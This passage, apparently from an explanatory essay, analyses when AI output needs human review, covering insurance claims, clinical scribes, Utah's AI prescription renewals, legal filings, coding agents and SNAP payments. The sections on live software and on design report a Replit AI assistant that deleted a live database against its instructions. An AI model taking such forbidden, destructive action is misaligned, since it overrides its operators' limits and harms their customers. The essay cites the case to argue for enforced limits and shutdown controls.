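| $50,000 | 70% | 1 in 1,750 |
| $50,000 | 35% | 1 in 875 |
| $5 million | 70% | 1 in 175,000 |

The rule only compares review with no review, and sometimes neither is good enough. At one error in 100, the errors that reviewers miss cost $150 per claim, on top of the $20 review. The insurer would do better without the model if employees could handle claims themselves for less than $170 each, including the cost of their mistakes.

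The insurer also needs evidence before it stops reviewing claims. By the rule of three, 5,250 claims without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,750. Because the reviewers miss 30% of errors, the insurer needs 7,500 reviews that find no error, which cost $150,000.

Reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing an error takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it, and c minutes if it gets through. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the checking time that minimises the total is

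V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Below an error rate of q†, checking takes more time than it saves. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is about 0.85%:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

A better model therefore saves reviewers time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the model is good enough to need no checking. This assumes that reviewers know the model's error rate. If the rate is 10% and a reviewer believes it is 1%, she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors make the total 33.5 minutes longer. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer figures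 and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Human reviewers may behave differently.

### When averages don't settle the matter

An agent can be profitable on average and still risk a loss that its owner can't cover. Suppose a company with $20 million in reserves runs an agent that earns $12 on each of a million actions a year, and each action has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $100 million loss. The average loss is $10 per action, so the agent appears to make a $2 profit. But there is a 39% chance of at least one such loss within five years, and even after five years of earnings the company would have only $80 million to cover it. The company would go bankrupt, and the people harmed would bear the rest of the loss.

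If the possible harm has no upper limit, the formula recommends review at any error rate. Review alone is still not enough, because reviewers who catch 70% of errors let 30% of the disasters through, and later profits cannot compensate a patient who has died. In such cases, the designer has to prevent the worst outcome or make it survivable before comparing average costs.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

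Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If a person can do a job in 30 minutes and check it in five, 100 jobs take 800 minutes with the assistant (500 to check them all and 300 to redo the ten failures), compared with 3,000 by hand. If the agent acts alone, all ten failures reach customers.

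The assistant is worth using only if checking is much quicker than doing the work and people notice the failures. Even a perfect assistant could make this job only six times faster, because someone would still have to check its output. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI said leading models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if nothing failed, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

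Many deployed agents work as assistants. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Systems with nearly the same accuracy can still need different amounts of human review. The paper cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

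### How well people catch AI errors

The 70% catch rate in the insurance example may be generous. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants.

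Doctors also miss many errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one doctor caught all four, and 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. According to epocrates, a medical information service, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

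Training and experience only partly protect doctors from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that average accuracy was 84.9% for doctors who received sound advice and 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

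But human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which one group saw the chatbot's advice along with its benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice.

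Rare errors are probably harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites long-standing research in which people watching for a signal detected it less often as it became rarer and as they watched for longer. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 50% of silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

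In all of these experiments with AI advice or code, at least a fifth of the cases contained an error. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each claim and meets one error in 1,750 would see an error about once in 146 hours of work, and we can't assume she would still catch 70% of them. At one error in 1,000, the model's errors cost an average of $50 per claim without review. A $20 review prevents $35 of that loss if the reviewer catches 70% of errors, but only $17.50 if she catches 35%, which is less than the review costs. An employer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the claims, which also gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

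### Clinical work

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone.

Other models can catch some of these errors by comparing the note with the transcript, although this cannot reveal a symptom that the patient never mentioned. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on sound notes and flawed copies of them. The checkers scored the flawed copy lower 79–94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked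 for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones.

Clinicians usually edit and approve the draft, which took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations cited by *For the record*. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), family doctor Tim Burdick doesn't foresee a time when a patient portal can reply without a clinician editing the message first.

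Utah has gone further with prescriptions. Around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions there. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a plan in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class on its own. The system covers 190 common drugs but no pain medicines, ADHD medicines or injections.

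TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months, when doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. A request for more information doesn't mean a renewal would have caused harm. But even 250 error-free renewals in a class would show only that the error rate for that class is below 1.2%.

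A check against medical records can catch a wrong dose or a known interaction between two listed drugs, but not a side effect that the patient hasn't reported. The patient suffers the harm, and it is less clear who pays for it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but Michelle Mello of Stanford considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked the state to suspend the pilot.

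### Legal filings

Invented quotations and court decisions are embarrassing in legal work, but they are among the easiest errors to catch. Pan and colleagues describe a Deloitte Australia report for the Australian government that cited works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court. A program can cheaply look up every citation and compare every quotation with the original. This is worthwhile even when the error rate is low. If a model invents one citation in 1,000, about 4% of filings with 40 citations will contain at least one invented citation.

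Checking whether a real decision supports the argument is harder, because someone has to read and interpret it. Noticing that the filing leaves out a decision that favours the other side is hardest. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar weakness when AI reviewers checked ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best reviewer caught 71 of the errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions.

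A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, and an error may lose the client the case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. For this reason, AI usually drafts and a lawyer reviews and signs. Automatic citation checks would leave the lawyer more time to look for missing arguments. People who take legal advice directly from a chatbot don't have a lawyer reviewing it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Any business that followed it could have faced penalties.

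### Live software and money transfers

A coding agent's mistake can affect every customer as soon as its code goes live. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Automatic tests catch only the faults they cover, so silent defects can pass them all. The company running the software pays for repairs, but its customers may lose data or service.

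*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys of businesses by the trade publication VentureBeat. In August, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said their organisations let agents make some changes to live software with only automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Among organisations that tested AI before release, 61% had released at least one agent or feature in the previous year that passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers.

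These figures are weak evidence of a trend. The August survey had 140 respondents, and each month's survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August respondents made final purchasing decisions, but the share also fell among people with that role, from 88% to 61%. The survey didn't establish why. It also combined current practice with plans, and only 32% of the August respondents with agents already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes.

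Automatic checks can also find some payment errors but not others. From October 2027, US states that make too many errors in food assistance (SNAP) payments will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a system in which AI flags possible errors and an experienced employee checks them before the money goes out. The AI could detect that a caseworker had copied a wage incorrectly from a payslip, but not that an applicant had a job he hadn't disclosed.

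In the simulation, AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, 80% of its flags are correct, and employees fix 80% of the real errors they check. At five minutes per flag, each corrected error takes about eight minutes of work. To achieve the same result, having employees check the riskiest cases without flags costs about seven times as much as combining flags with risk scores. The 80% rates are assumptions, and even if they hold, 36% of the visible errors remain. States pay the penalty for a high error rate, while a household that receives too little has less money for food.

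### Designs that lower the reliability needed

Designers can reduce the loss from each error instead of the number of errors. If the insurer holds each payment for three days, notices 95% of the wrong ones in that time and spends $500 to cancel each, its average loss per error falls from $50,000 to $2,975. Review is then worth its cost only if more than about one claim in 104 has an error, instead of one in 1,750. Software teams get a similar benefit from backups and the ability to restore an earlier version.

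Spending limits cap the loss from an agent's errors. With a limit of $1,000 per payment, review is worth its cost only if more than one payment in 35 is wrong. An agent could still lose $100,000 by making 100 wrong payments, so it needs a limit on the total as well. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore written instructions, as Replit's assistant did. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account", with separate controls that it can't override and a way for people to shut it down.

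Staged release limits how many people an unknown fault can affect. Suppose a new version wrongly approves one claim in 100. If it handled all of an insurer's 5,000 daily claims, the insurer would lose $2.5 million a day. If it handled 1% of them, it would make about one error every two days, and the insurer could stop it after the first. Utah's review of the first 250 renewals in each class follows the same principle. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a system after its approval without the same scrutiny. After a large change, the system should therefore return to the first stage.

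Independent checks work best when they use different information. A bank can confirm that an account belongs to the person named on a claim, which a second model reading the same forged invoice can't do. Different models can still help if a person investigates everything any of them flags, rather than only what a majority flags. Litvak's reviewers together caught 93 errors this way, while the best one alone caught 71. He didn't measure false alarms, which this rule would increase.

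A safe fallback is what the system does when its confidence is low or a check fails. The insurer can freeze a payment and pass it to an employee. But stopping can cause harm, since a patient waiting for a doctor to approve a renewal may run out of medicine. The fallback also needs enough staff. If the insurer's model referred 28% of 5,000 daily claims, the rate at which Utah's system refers renewals, employees would have 1,400 claims a day to handle.

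### What sets the pace of automation

Some people expect these precautions to become unnecessary as models improve. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls a strong form of this view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove any remaining obstacles. The paper attributes this belief to many heads of AI companies, who predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years.

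Some evidence suggests that models become more reliable as they become more capable. Newer models are better calibrated and break fewer rules than older ones. Reasoning models are also generally more reliable than other models, although Rabanser and colleagues found that their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation among the things that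 take time.

The gap between the two kinds of work can narrow. Fox and colleagues made it easier to check a note for omissions by listing specific facts to look for. But their method still missed most omissions, and in law or research it may be much harder to list what a complete answer should contain.

Organisations can also automate before the evidence supports it. Utah, for example, approved AI prescription renewals before its own licensing board knew of the agreement. A careful organisation would need time to collect evidence even if its model were already perfect. An insurer with 5,000 claims a day would need a day and a half to collect 7,500 clean reviews, while one with 50 claims a day would need 150 days. Safe automation is therefore likely to come much sooner to large volumes of similar cases than to rare and expensive decisions.
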